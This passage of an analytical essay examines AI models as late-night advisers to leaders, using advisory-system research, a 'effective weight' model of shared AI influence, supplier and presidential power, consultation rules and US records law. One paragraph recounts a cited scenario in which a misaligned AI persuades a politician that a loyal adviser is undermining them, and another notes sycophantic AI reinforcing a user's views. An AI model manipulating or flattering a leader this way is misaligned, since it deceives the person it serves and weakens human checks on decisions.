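Jimmy Carter's first two years came close to George's design. Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examined four decisions from that period: the proposal for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, the war in the Horn of Africa, the normalisation of relations with China, and the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens found the basic principles sound but disagreed with several details.

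When Carter's advisers mostly agreed, the system didn't produce a range of options. This is a fairly serious gap, because a leader most needs someone to suggest an alternative when advisers agree. Moens thought the custodian could help in such cases by joining the debate, as long as it didn't become a habit. He also saw little problem with custodians making speeches or conducting diplomacy. In his account, the system declined because the custodian stopped protecting the free flow of information and open participation, which is a narrower fault than taking on too many jobs.

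The 2006 review of American strategy in Iraq is harder to reconcile with George's prohibition than with Destler's point about confidence. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy Review* concludes that Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser, was an honest broker and improved the process. He was also a policy entrepreneur, someone who connects a problem to a new solution. He could do both mainly because others saw him as a credible agent of the president. This is only one case, and a less careful official could use the same closeness to the president to shut down debate.

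Pfiffner also describes how John Burke and colleagues compared two decisions on Vietnam. In 1954 Eisenhower decided against sending ground troops after hearing his advisers disagree. He said his method was to get everyone with responsibility for a subject in front of him and "listen to them debate". In 1965 Johnson escalated the war. John McCone, the CIA director at the time, recorded that Johnson "wanted no more divisions of opinion", although some disagreement continued.

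The contrast is instructive but not a clean test, because the presidents faced different situations. Haney notes that Burke and his co-author also found that each president's style and the political climate mattered. According to George's article, the advocacy in 1954 was unusually vigorous and effective, yet none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they were saying. A lively debate can still be poorly informed, and an AI with good sources might have helped that one a great deal.

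Haney also cites a broader study by Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth, which compared American foreign-policy crises and found that decisions were more likely to fail when the process behind them had more defects. Historians tend to look harder for mistakes in a disaster than in a success, so this relationship may look stronger than it is.

Eisenhower liked to listen to debates, but he bypassed his advisory system for the secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Wilt describes how a handful of officials managed the flights without the National Security Council's knowledge. About two weeks before a summit in Paris, Eisenhower approved one more flight, and the Soviets shot it down on 1 May 1960. The administration assumed the pilot was dead and claimed the aircraft was a stray weather plane, but the Soviets had him alive. The reasons for secrecy were understandable, but it left nobody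 outside the small group in a position to question the assumption about the pilot.

More disagreement isn't always better. In *Groupthink or Deadlock*, Kowert warns that too much advice can leave leaders with certain styles unable to decide. According to Pfiffner, Kowert thinks Eisenhower did best with conflicting opinions, while Reagan was more comfortable with consensus and a smaller circle of advisers. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* uses "polythink" to describe groups with so many views, and so little commitment among members to one another, that their decisions fragment. A prime minister stuck between 80 and 100 days may turn to an AI just to end the argument.

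A more basic objection is that leaders choose advisory systems to suit themselves. Their choice depends on how they process information, how they handle conflict and how much control they want, and they rarely change a system once it is running. A president who hates arguments may therefore ignore advice to adopt multiple advocacy, even if the advice is sound. In an exchange that Wilt reproduces, Sorensen said that each president should decide in the way that is "most comfortable", and most effective, for him. A private conversation with an AI is likely to be very comfortable for a leader who finds arguments tiring.

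### What 2,685 meetings show

The case studies can't establish whether it generally matters who takes part in a debate. The study of 2,685 American foreign-policy meetings from 1947 to 1988 gives better evidence. Of these, 791 were formal sessions of the National Security Council and the rest were informal, some with just the president and one adviser.

The researchers couldn't ask the participants how hawkish they were, so they estimated it from each person's background. They took Cold War surveys of American foreign-policy elites, which included fifteen questions on subjects such as using force to contain communism, and used a machine-learning model to find how the answers varied with party, education, sex, decade of birth, and military, combat or diplomatic experience. They then applied the model to the people in the meetings, correcting for changes in the parties' positions on foreign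 policy. This method avoids the circularity of calling people hawks because they recommended force. But it measures individuals crudely, since two people with the same background get much the same score however differently they think.

Participants who scored at the 80th percentile for hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to recommend conflictual policies than those at the 20th. In a sample of 258 meetings, participants disagreed openly in 64 percent, and about one in three of the presidents' contributions asked for information or advice.

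Participants' scores also predicted decisions. The researchers found 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 conflictual and 248 cooperative. They averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the most dovish group to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions. Ordinary changes in who attends are much smaller, and moving a tenth of the way along that range would raise the expected number by about 12 percent.

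The president's own hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions, but the study covers only eight presidents, too few to show that presidents don't matter. The researchers allowed for each meeting's subject and for differences between administrations, and the results held both in and out of crises. Hawkishness among advisers varied far more within administrations than between them, so presidents weren't just hiring people as hawkish as themselves. But nobody assigned advisers to meetings at random, so presidents may have invited hawks when they already intended to be tough.

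These findings support George's concern with who gets to argue and with what resources. They don't show that balanced groups decide better, since a conflictual decision can be the right one. It's also impossible to tell from them whether advisers changed a president's mind or supplied an opinion on something the president hadn't thought about. An AI could have either effect, and in a private consultation it is the only adviser.

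### When the leader reopens the question alone

Leaders often reopen questions their staff thought were closed, which can be useful. In remarks reported by Defense One (2022), Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, described taking the president a consensus recommendation after several layers of review. Biden, who might have spent the day on domestic policy, would question a premise that the experts hadn't properly considered. Sullivan said this happened "more often than you might think" and improved the process.

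Biden put his question to the people who had written the recommendation, so they could answer it or do more work. A prime minister who asks an AI the same question in private may get an excellent answer, but the officials don't learn that the premise was in doubt, and they can't correct the answer if it's wrong.

The earlier debate still helps. A prime minister who has heard the energy adviser mention the closed pipeline can tell the AI about it, or discount an answer of 80 days that ignores it. Having heard the finance minister, the prime minister also knows which costs to ask about. The debate helps much less with anything that first comes up that night. If the AI suggests renting storage in a neighbouring country, which neither adviser mentioned, the prime minister can't know that the energy ministry considered this last year and found the tanks full.

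At that point the prime minister has to do the custodian's job alone. George doubted that a leader could adequately play even a more modest role, that of the generalist whose naive questions help a group of experts.

Stress makes organised disagreement harder. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, describes bolstering, in which someone facing a painful choice mentally plays up one option and plays down the others so that they can stop deliberating. Sycophantic subordinates make bolstering worse, and an AI that mostly supports what its user already thinks could do the same.

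Leaders want comfort as well as advice. George mentions that Johnson grew uneasy after a decision unless at least one adviser fully backed it. Calvin Coolidge kept his friend Frank Stearns nearby for company but wouldn't consult him on anything, which kept comfort and advice apart. An AI on a leader's phone can easily end up providing both.

The fifth premise is therefore too strong if it means that existing checks have no effect on a private consultation. Multiple advocacy affects what the leader brings to the consultation, and that may be enough when the AI discusses matters the advisers have already covered. But the custodian can't correct a malfunction in a conversation that only the leader has seen.

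## Whether one AI adviser concentrates influence

The five premises describe only the leader and the AI model. Whether influence over decisions gathers in one source also depends on everyone else, because one source's share can grow only if other shares shrink. Influence becomes more concentrated if the AI's share comes from several independent ministers, but it may become less concentrated if that share comes from a chief of staff who used to settle everything.

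Influence can concentrate within one leader's circle, when a single source accounts for most of what influences that leader's decisions. It can concentrate across a government, when ministries, regulators and the legislature all rely on the same model, even if none of them relies on it heavily. It can also concentrate in the company that trains and instructs the model, because one update can change the advice that all its customers get. Influence can be concentrated at one of these levels and not at another. For example, a prime minister might rely heavily on a model that nobody else in government uses, or might never use AI while every ministry drafts its papers with the same model.

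### Effective weight

Suppose the prime minister gives four advisers and the AI a weight of 0.2 each, so that the gas reserve is the plain average of five figures. The AI seems to have a fifth of the influence. But suppose half of each adviser's advice comes from the same model, in the sense that raising the model's answer by ten days would raise the adviser's by five. Raising the model's answer by ten days then raises the decision by two days directly and by another four through the advisers. The model's effective weight, meaning its total influence by both routes, is

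effective weight = direct weight + advisers' combined weight × share of their advice that comes from the model

or 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The table varies the share.

| Share of each adviser's advice that comes from the model | Effective weight | After the prime minister stops asking the AI | After the advisers also take over its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
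| 25% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a share of one half, removing the AI from the last place leaves it with an indirect influence of 0.4 if the advisers' weights stay the same and the prime minister fills the gap with personal judgment. If the advisers take over the AI's weight instead, its indirect influence is 0.5. A complete ban on late-night consultations would therefore remove at most a third of the model's influence.

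Advisers can also reduce the AI's effective weight. It falls to 0.42 if the energy adviser exaggerates to counter the AI, recommending four fewer days for every ten the AI adds, while the other three advisers still take half their advice from it.

A prime minister who knew that the advisers shared a source would presumably trust their agreement less. But the advisers may not mention it, since only 15 percent of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent. If the shared source goes unmentioned, four advisers and an AI that all estimate roughly 80 days will look like five independent opinions.

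*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which an AI tells a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The chief of staff then seems to confirm it, having noticed that the adviser is rarely at work and leaves much of the job to his own AI. The scenario concerns hostile systems far more capable than those leaders have used so far, but an AI that isn't hostile could also influence a leader indirectly, through other people, just by giving them ordinary help with drafting.

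### One model in many offices

The American Defense Department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, suggests how quickly offices can come to share a model. It went from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million a day by the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The September figure was more than 2 million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The only commercial models on the platform were versions of Google's Gemini until 31 August, when the department added ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

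These figures measure reach, which is a poor guide to influence. Vincent, for example, mentions filling in travel forms as one use. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a use that could matter more. Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, so a model's wording and assumptions can reach legislators who have never used it.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people who also learn from it. People repeatedly revise their estimates by averaging the views around them. The AI combines their views, giving some people more weight than others, and feeds the result back to them.

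For example, suppose the energy ministry thinks the country needs 100 days of gas and the finance ministry thinks 60. Without an AI, they average their views and agree on 80. With an AI that learns only from the finance ministry's papers, and so starts at 60, the ministries first talk to each other and reach 80. They then consult the AI, give its estimate half the weight, and move to 70. The AI meanwhile updates halfway from 60 towards the finance ministry's 80, so it also reaches 70 and everyone agrees. The finance ministry's original estimate now counts for three-quarters of the result instead of half.

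The finance ministry has gained influence in this example, perhaps only because it publishes more. The AI has no opinion of its own, and neither its supplier nor the prime minister has gained anything. Some of the influence that passes through a model may belong to whoever wrote the text it learned from.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one general AI with several specialised ones, each learning from people who know a particular subject. Replacing the specialists with the generalist makes the group's conclusions worse on at least one subject. That favours separate AIs for energy and finance over one for the whole government. However, nobody in their model receives new information after the start, so it applies better to long-standing assumptions, such as how cold an average winter is, than to recent events, such as a pipeline closure.

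### The supplier and the president

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the companies that build AI models could gain influence "even when access among users is perfectly equal". They also consider the more familiar worry that rich campaigns and governments will get the most persuasive AI and defeat everyone else. But even if both sides had it, the companies could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

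Suppose the energy and finance ministers use the same AI to write their papers. The finance minister wants to plan for an average winter, and the energy minister wants to plan for the coldest in twenty years. If the model argues confidently for the first plan and hedges on the second, the finance minister has an advantage even though both ministers have equal access to the model.

Suppliers control some of the most effective ways to make a model persuasive. In the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training and instructions mattered more than tailoring messages to the listener or making the model larger. The supplier controls the training, though customers can often write some of the instructions. A supplier who wanted to tilt a government's decision would therefore have the means, but this doesn't show that any supplier has done so.

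In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) worries about the president instead. According to the constitutional theory of the unitary executive, all executive power belongs to the president, so the president should control everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department employee, thinks this has always been impossible in practice because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees. Presidents have been able to attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and have left the rest to officials.

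He describes how AI could change that. A government would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then run every memo through it to check that the memo matches the president's preferences. The model could also supply an opinion on matters the president has never considered, such as wetland permits or the labelling of organic food. Staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct it to stop it drifting.

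In Rozenshtein's account, the president gains power at the expense of officials, and the model succeeds by leaning only the way the president does. In the supplier argument, the company gains power, possibly at the president's expense, because the model has a lean the president didn't choose. One could test the two accounts by varying the president's stated priorities and the company's training separately, and checking which affects the advice across departments.

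Rozenshtein's mechanism also works at the opposite end of government from an adviser the leader hears last. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion of the lecture with Goldsmith, another law professor, he said that such a model would be least useful in the president's own office, where the number of decisions is already manageable. DiNapoli wrote his article partly as a reply, arguing that the bigger change would come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office. That arrangement is much closer to having an AI model as the last adviser heard.

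Officials sometimes refuse orders that a perfectly obedient AI system would carry out. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recalls that the leaders of the Treasury and the tax service declined to audit people for being on Richard Nixon's enemies list, although Nixon could have fired them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended the president's power to fire officials without cause to commissioners of formerly independent agencies. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter add in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that officials may face prosecution under a later president and sometimes leak evidence of abuses. They expect AI systems to refuse orders or leak evidence only if the law requires it.

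Goldsmith doubted that a model could represent a president so well. He brought up a second American strike on a boat off Venezuela, which Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thought Trump would "absolutely" have ordered it if he could have avoided bad publicity. If someone who studies the presidency can disagree with the president about what he wants, a model trained on his speeches may struggle too. Goldsmith also questioned whether the government was competent enough to build such a system within five years. Rozenshtein's reply was reasonable and much more modest than the lecture. He said the model only has to represent the president better than human subordinates do, and that even a 10 percent more powerful presidency would be a big change.

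A president's model would probably run on a supplier's technology, so both kinds of concentration could occur together. Vincent describes a dispute in which the supplier and the government each had some leverage. Anthropic wanted contract terms to stop the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled those actions illegal. Both sides in that dispute knew what they disagreed about. O'Keefe and colleagues list hidden changes to a model's behaviour among the risks of buying AI, and the government could not negotiate over a change it did not know about.

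### How an AI could spread influence

Many leaders already depend too much on one adviser, and for them an AI may be the best available way to reduce that dependence. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, and the same calculation works for advisers.

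| Sources of influence | Equivalent number of equal voices |
|---|---|
| Five equal, independent voices | 5.0 |
| A chief of staff with 0.6 and four advisers with 0.1 each | 2.5 |
| The same group, after an independent AI takes a weight of 0.2 | 3.4 |
| The same group and AI, if everyone else takes half their advice from it | 2.4 |

A president with a chief of staff like H. R. Haldeman is in the second row. Asking an AI at midnight moves the president to the third row, which is an improvement. Subordinates may also be less inclined to hide facts if they know the president can check with an AI.

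An AI will also argue for almost any position. A department with a small staff can use it to write a paper as polished as the Treasury's, which would go some way towards the equal resources that Alexander George wanted for rival advocates. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that small charities and local campaigners could compete with much richer opponents if persuasive AI became cheap. They also suggest that people might be better informed, provided the AI's claims were accurate and people could absorb them.

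A single model can give opposing sides different answers. After South Korea's president published an answer from Gemini, his opponents quickly got answers that suited them. *Один чат-бот, два ответа* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, reports that the episode prompted suggestions to make the AI president and to bring it into the opposition party's leadership. If a model gives both sides their best arguments, it adds to the debate without deciding it.

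Leaders can also ignore the advice or switch models, which is much easier than replacing a defence secretary. The Pentagon now has three suppliers on one platform, and an official told Vincent that it wants to avoid depending on any of them.

These are strong points, but most depend on what people do. The model gives the opposing case if the leader asks for it. Switching models helps if their advice differs, but in Stanford FSI's account of the Japanese election, five models from three companies gave the same advice because they had access to the same sources.

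People can ignore advice more easily when they recognize it as advice. Analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly accepted the agent's choices about method, and many may not have thought of those choices as advice. Some executives expect to follow an AI's advice even when they recognize it. DiNapoli cites research by SAP, which sells AI software, in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of what an AI told them.

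Who has access to the AI could also change. Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government* asks whether a president could treat a very capable AI as a kind of weapon and veto other people's use of it, and whether an opposition party would get to use it at all. If only the president's side could consult the AI, it would do little to help the president's critics.

The last row of the table is the main reason for caution. If the chief of staff and the advisers all take half their advice from the AI, the president is slightly worse off than before, and the AI has the 0.6 that the chief of staff used to have. The case that AI spreads influence is therefore strongest when the leader uses it and the advisers don't, or when they use models with different sources.

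### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion depends most on the premise that AI advice changes decisions. This premise has good support, but the evidence comes mainly from people who weren't leaders. The premise must hold for advisers as well as the leader to produce the larger effective weights. The conclusion also assumes that the advisers' views don't remain independent of the model, which isn't one of the five premises.

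If an AI adviser consistently leans one way, that matters more across a government or among all of a company's customers than within one leader's circle, because many small influences add up in the same direction.

The leader could still be at risk if the other premises are false. If the prime minister consults the AI early in the day rather than last, or if advice heard last has no special force, the advisers' reliance on the model still gives it an influence of 0.4. Even a cabinet that checks every AI answer may miss a shared mistake if the ministers prepared with the same model. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that powerful people should be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". Such a network protects a leader much better if its members got their information from sources other than the model.

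Nobody seems to have measured effective weight in a real government, but an exercise could estimate it. Researchers would give several teams the same gas problem and secretly raise the model's answer by ten days for half of them. If those teams' decisions averaged six days higher than the others', the effective weight would be 0.6. In a third set of teams, the researchers would raise only the answer the leader sees, to find how much of the effect was direct. In the example, this would move the decision by two days.

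For real decisions, where nobody should tamper with the advice, advisers could write down a figure before consulting a model and another afterwards. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could fund a presidential model on condition that it keeps its prompts, outputs and logs. Those records would help trace direct influence, but they would not show what advisers had asked their own models the day before.

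If sharing a model concentrates influence, recommendations should become more alike among departments that adopt the same one than among departments that don't. The Pentagon's move from one supplier to three allows a rough test in reverse, by comparing papers from before and after August 2026. The best time to look for a supplier's influence is just after it updates its model. If the advice in dozens of ministries shifts the same way that week, and no outside event explains the shift, the company has influence over all of them, whether or not it meant to use it.

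## Rules on when the AI is consulted and who sees its answer

A prime minister has little control over the models that ministers use to prepare their papers, but can decide when to consult an AI personally and who sees its answer. The prime minister could write down a view before asking, ask the AI before the human advisers, ask only during meetings, circulate the answer for replies, hear from a named person afterwards, or wait before acting. These six rules all depend on the prime minister's cooperation, because staff can't enforce a rule about conversations they don't know are happening.

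### Writing down a view first

Suppose the prime minister leaves the gas meeting, writes "100 days, because of the pipeline" on a card, and only then asks the AI, which answers 80 days. To accept that answer, the prime minister has to give up a figure with a written reason behind it. If the final order is for 80 days, the card also shows how far the conversation moved the decision, which the prime minister might not otherwise notice.

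Research on AI-assisted decisions gives some support to having leaders record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the tool's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, than those who saw its findings from the start. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did, but people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings, so a leader who can drop such a rule at any time may do so.

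People who have committed to an answer also resist good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets of human and AI judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. People switched only 34 percent of the time when the AI correctly disagreed with their first judgment, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, this resistance left many errors uncorrected. A prime minister has a better reason to resist when they know something the AI doesn't, such as that a pipeline has closed.

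Confidence seems to matter as well as commitment. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people solving visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Someone who would switch half the time at one confidence level would switch about 37 percent of the time at the next level up. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so a confident leader may be less likely to switch even when mistaken.

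People who write down their own figure first can still be swayed by an AI's advice. Participants in the city-manager experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also made their own forecast first, yet they gave the personal AI's advice a weight of about 0.55 when it was the only advice they received.

This rule takes little time in a crisis, since a leader with ten minutes to decide can spare one to write a sentence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people made emergency medical decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, against a countdown clock. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people had given 58 of the 70 answers before it appeared, and they then switched to a wrong answer in only two of those 58.

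The easiest way to ignore the rule is to fill in the card afterwards. A leader can also defeat it by accident by writing their view in the chat. According to AlgorithmWatch, Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, gives the AI his unstructured thoughts, asks it for a structure and two or three more ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. He starts with his own thoughts, but sharing them can bias the AI's answers towards them, so leaders should keep what they write on the card out of the chat.

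### Asking the AI first

If the AI answers before the advisers speak, all of them can reply to it. The energy adviser can mention the pipeline, and the finance minister can ask where the forecast came from. The danger is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they hear and don't move far enough from it in response to later advice.

Suppose the prime minister has no figure in mind and adopts the first one they hear. The adviser says 100 days, the AI says 80, and later advice gets a weight of 0.3. If the AI speaks last, the prime minister moves from 100 to 94. If the AI speaks first, the prime minister moves from 80 to only 86. Moving the AI from last to first therefore raises its weight from 0.3 to 0.7. The table also includes the weight of 0.54 that general practitioners gave to AI risk assessments, and the case of a prime minister who starts with their own figure.

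| Order | AI's weight if later advice gets 0.3 | AI's weight if later advice gets 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, then AI | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| AI, then adviser | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Own figure, adviser, then AI | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Own figure, AI, then adviser | 0.21 | 0.25 |

If a leader has no prior view, consulting the AI first reduces its influence only if later advice gets more than half the weight. Consulting it first reduces its influence in both columns when the leader already has a figure. The two rules work better together than the second does alone.

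In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of AI and human input affects people's opinions. They asked 278 people in the United States to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as purchases for a friend. After the product description, participants saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and then the other. The researchers rewrote some summaries to turn praise into criticism, so that the two sources could conflict. Participants gave their opinion after each stage.

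Whichever source participants saw first anchored their judgment. The AI summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Only the reviews could change an impression the other source had already made. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

If leaders behave like these shoppers, an AI that speaks last already has less influence than one that speaks first, and moving it to the front would be a mistake. The result also conflicts with Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which predicts that later items carry more weight when people judge a short, conflicting series item by item. But a summary that follows the reviews adds little, and readers can check it against what they have just read, while a leader's AI may bring new arguments at night, days after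 the advisers spoke. The experiment also used garbage bags, which few people feel strongly about. It therefore doesn't show that last place is harmless for a head of government, but it does give reason not to assume that first place is safer.

Ministers may make matters worse by echoing the AI if they believe the prime minister admires it. The Sanhedrin had its junior judges speak first so that they wouldn't echo their seniors. Similarly, an official could put the question to the AI before the meeting and keep the answer sealed until each minister has written down a figure. The ministers could then compare the AI's 80 with their own estimates and argue about the differences.

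In a crisis, consulting the AI before the advisers takes almost no extra time, since it can answer while they are on their way. But its answer may be out of date by the time the advisers finish, which gives the leader a legitimate reason to ask again that night. Asking again is also the easiest way to evade the rule, because the leader can truthfully say that the AI went first.

### In the meeting, or in circulation

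If leaders use the AI only in meetings, ministers can dispute the question as well as the answer. If the prime minister types "How do we manage on 80 days?" on a shared screen, the energy adviser can object before anyone presses enter. AlgorithmWatch supports proposals that officials try several prompts for the same task, which is easy when each minister can suggest one. It adds that teamwork brings these benefits only if people record their chatbot use and discuss it properly.

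The argument for leaders consulting an AI in meetings rather than alone is sensible, but experiments don't seem to have compared the two. Adelman's air defence pairs were still sensitive to the order of information, so having another person present isn't enough to prevent order effects. The benefit of meetings should come mainly from having people in the room who know different things.

At three in the morning those people may be asleep or on a plane. The prime minister must then either wait for them or do without the AI, so a strict version of the rule would deny a leader help when it might be most useful. At calmer times, the prime minister can most easily ignore the rule by going upstairs after the meeting and continuing the conversation with the AI, using the well-drafted prompt the meeting produced.

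Circulating the AI's answer can reach people who would never attend the meeting, such as the official who phoned the pipeline operator. It does not guarantee a better decision. At Krafton, Maria Park replied almost at once to the ChatGPT answer her chief executive forwarded, but the staff who saw ChatGPT's takeover strategy went along with it.

The people receiving the AI's answer need to see its full text, the exact question and the name of the model for a reply to be useful. Bryson, a scholar of AI governance, thinks leaders should say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. She does this herself, and in a recent talk she showed an AI-generated image on a slide that included the prompt and the name of the tool. She warns that the sources a chatbot cites may not be the ones behind its answer, but readers can still check whether those sources support it, provided someone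 has the time.

A clear label also helps reviewers see which parts to examine. AlgorithmWatch criticises the British government's AI guidance for instructing officials to review AI output while assuming they can identify what the AI contributed. An energy adviser who receives a note that reads "I am inclined towards 80 days" can't tell whether that view came from the AI.

The White House staff secretary might give officials two days to comment on a paper. In a crisis, the prime minister could shorten this to an hour and limit circulation to three people, who would still catch the pipeline if one of them worked on energy. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an adversary could learn from a leaked prompt which threats the leader takes seriously. The easiest ways to ignore the rule are to circulate only the welcome answers or to adopt an answer without mentioning the AI. Anthropic's trial with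 analysts suggests that people can do the latter unintentionally.

### A person who speaks after the AI

The prime minister could promise to always phone one person after consulting the AI, instead of asking many people to reply. For the gas reserve, that person would be the energy adviser, who would hear the AI's answer and say what was wrong with it.

Berger and colleagues studied a stricter arrangement, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers calculated how accurate this would have been in their ten datasets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI help. In every dataset, it was more accurate than letting one person decide with AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

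The gain came from how the two arrangements settle disagreements. In every 1,000 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person correctly in about 210 and incorrectly in 130. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was right and against it in 47 percent of the cases where it was wrong, and so decided about 210 of the 340 disagreements correctly. People who received the AI's advice sided with it in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right and against it in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong, and so decided about 175 correctly.

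The tiebreaker's weakness matters more when the worry is that the AI's advice will go unanswered. When the AI was wrong, the confirmation tree was almost 12 points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice directly. The same cases seem to have misled both the AI and the independent humans. A second opinion helps more when it comes from someone with other information, such as someone who has spoken to the pipeline operator, than from someone looking at the same evidence as the AI.

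The tiebreaker also has to be independent of the AI. If each person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the arrangement is right 82.6 percent of the time. If the tiebreaker always sides with the AI, accuracy falls to 80 percent, the same as the AI alone. An energy adviser who drafted the ministry's paper with the same model may be closer to the second case. The adviser should at least write down a figure before hearing the AI's answer.

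This arrangement suits yes-or-no questions best. Two estimates of the right gas reserve will rarely match exactly, so somebody would have to decide how big a difference counts as disagreement. A prime minister also can't let an official settle the matter without giving up part of the job, and so would treat the adviser's answer as advice.

Between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset. A leader who makes several important decisions a day would need people on call for many of them. In a crisis, phoning a tiebreaker is quicker than circulating a paper, but the arrangement fails if that person doesn't answer. The tiebreaker also becomes a new, human last voice, and only the leader hears the reply. Choosing the tiebreaker by subject limits that person's power, whereas giving the role permanently to a chief of staff would increase it.

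The leader can most easily get around the rule by naming someone who always agrees. Choosing the person before the question comes up makes this harder.

### Sleeping on it

After a late consultation, a waiting period would stop the prime minister from signing the gas order until, say, ten o'clock the next morning. The delay might weaken any advantage the AI gets from being fresh in the mind. When Miller and Campbell's participants heard the two sides of a lawsuit a week apart and then waited another week, neither side had a clear advantage. One night is a much shorter wait, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of an AI's effect on opinions disappears within months, but they did not measure how much disappears overnight.

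Leaders are unlikely to wait unless they agree to beforehand. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no AI advice and no money at stake declined to answer about 35 percent of the time. With AI advice, this fell to 1 percent, and putting money at stake raised it only to 7 percent. Money also made people more willing to override the AI, which improved their accuracy. The experiments didn't test a delay, but they suggest that once people have an AI's answer, they rarely feel the question is still open.

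A delay can also come before the answer. One method Buçinca and colleagues tested delayed the AI's suggestion so that people had time to think for themselves, which serves much the same purpose as writing down a view. A delay after the answer gives other people time to find a mistake, but only if somebody tells them what the AI said, so a prime minister who tells nobody will still not know about the pipeline at ten in the morning.

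The waiting period is the most dangerous of these rules in a fast crisis. Kennedy had about fifty hours between hearing the rival plans and announcing the blockade, so he could have waited a night, but a leader who learns that missiles are in the air can't. The rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies, but declaring an emergency then becomes the easiest way to avoid the wait. Requiring the leader to phone one named person before using the exception would make it less tempting to misuse.

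### What a president has to keep

Logging the conversation might seem simpler than any of these rules, and a US law already appears to require it. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 gave the country ownership of future presidents' records and ensured their preservation in the National Archives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. The act covers documentary materials that the president, the president's immediate staff or advisory units of the Executive Office create or receive during activities related to the president's official duties. A president who types a question about an invasion creates one document and receives another, so both the prompt and the answer seem to qualify.

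The Act also applies to any "reasonably segregable portion" of a document. If a president asks an AI about Venezuela and then about a family matter, archivists could keep only the first part of the conversation as a presidential record.

Most federal employees come under a different law, the Federal Records Act. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. That depends on what happens next, such as whether the agency relies on the answer in a decision or circulates it. Agencies can destroy some intermediate records once the next version exists. A department could therefore lawfully keep an option paper and discard the AI draft behind it, which would make the AI's influence through advisers hard to trace. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal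 Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight.

The agency rules could also discourage officials from sharing an AI's answer. An official who keeps the answer private is less likely to create a record than one who sends it to colleagues for comment, even though consulting colleagues is the safer way to decide.

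### The demand for Trump's prompts

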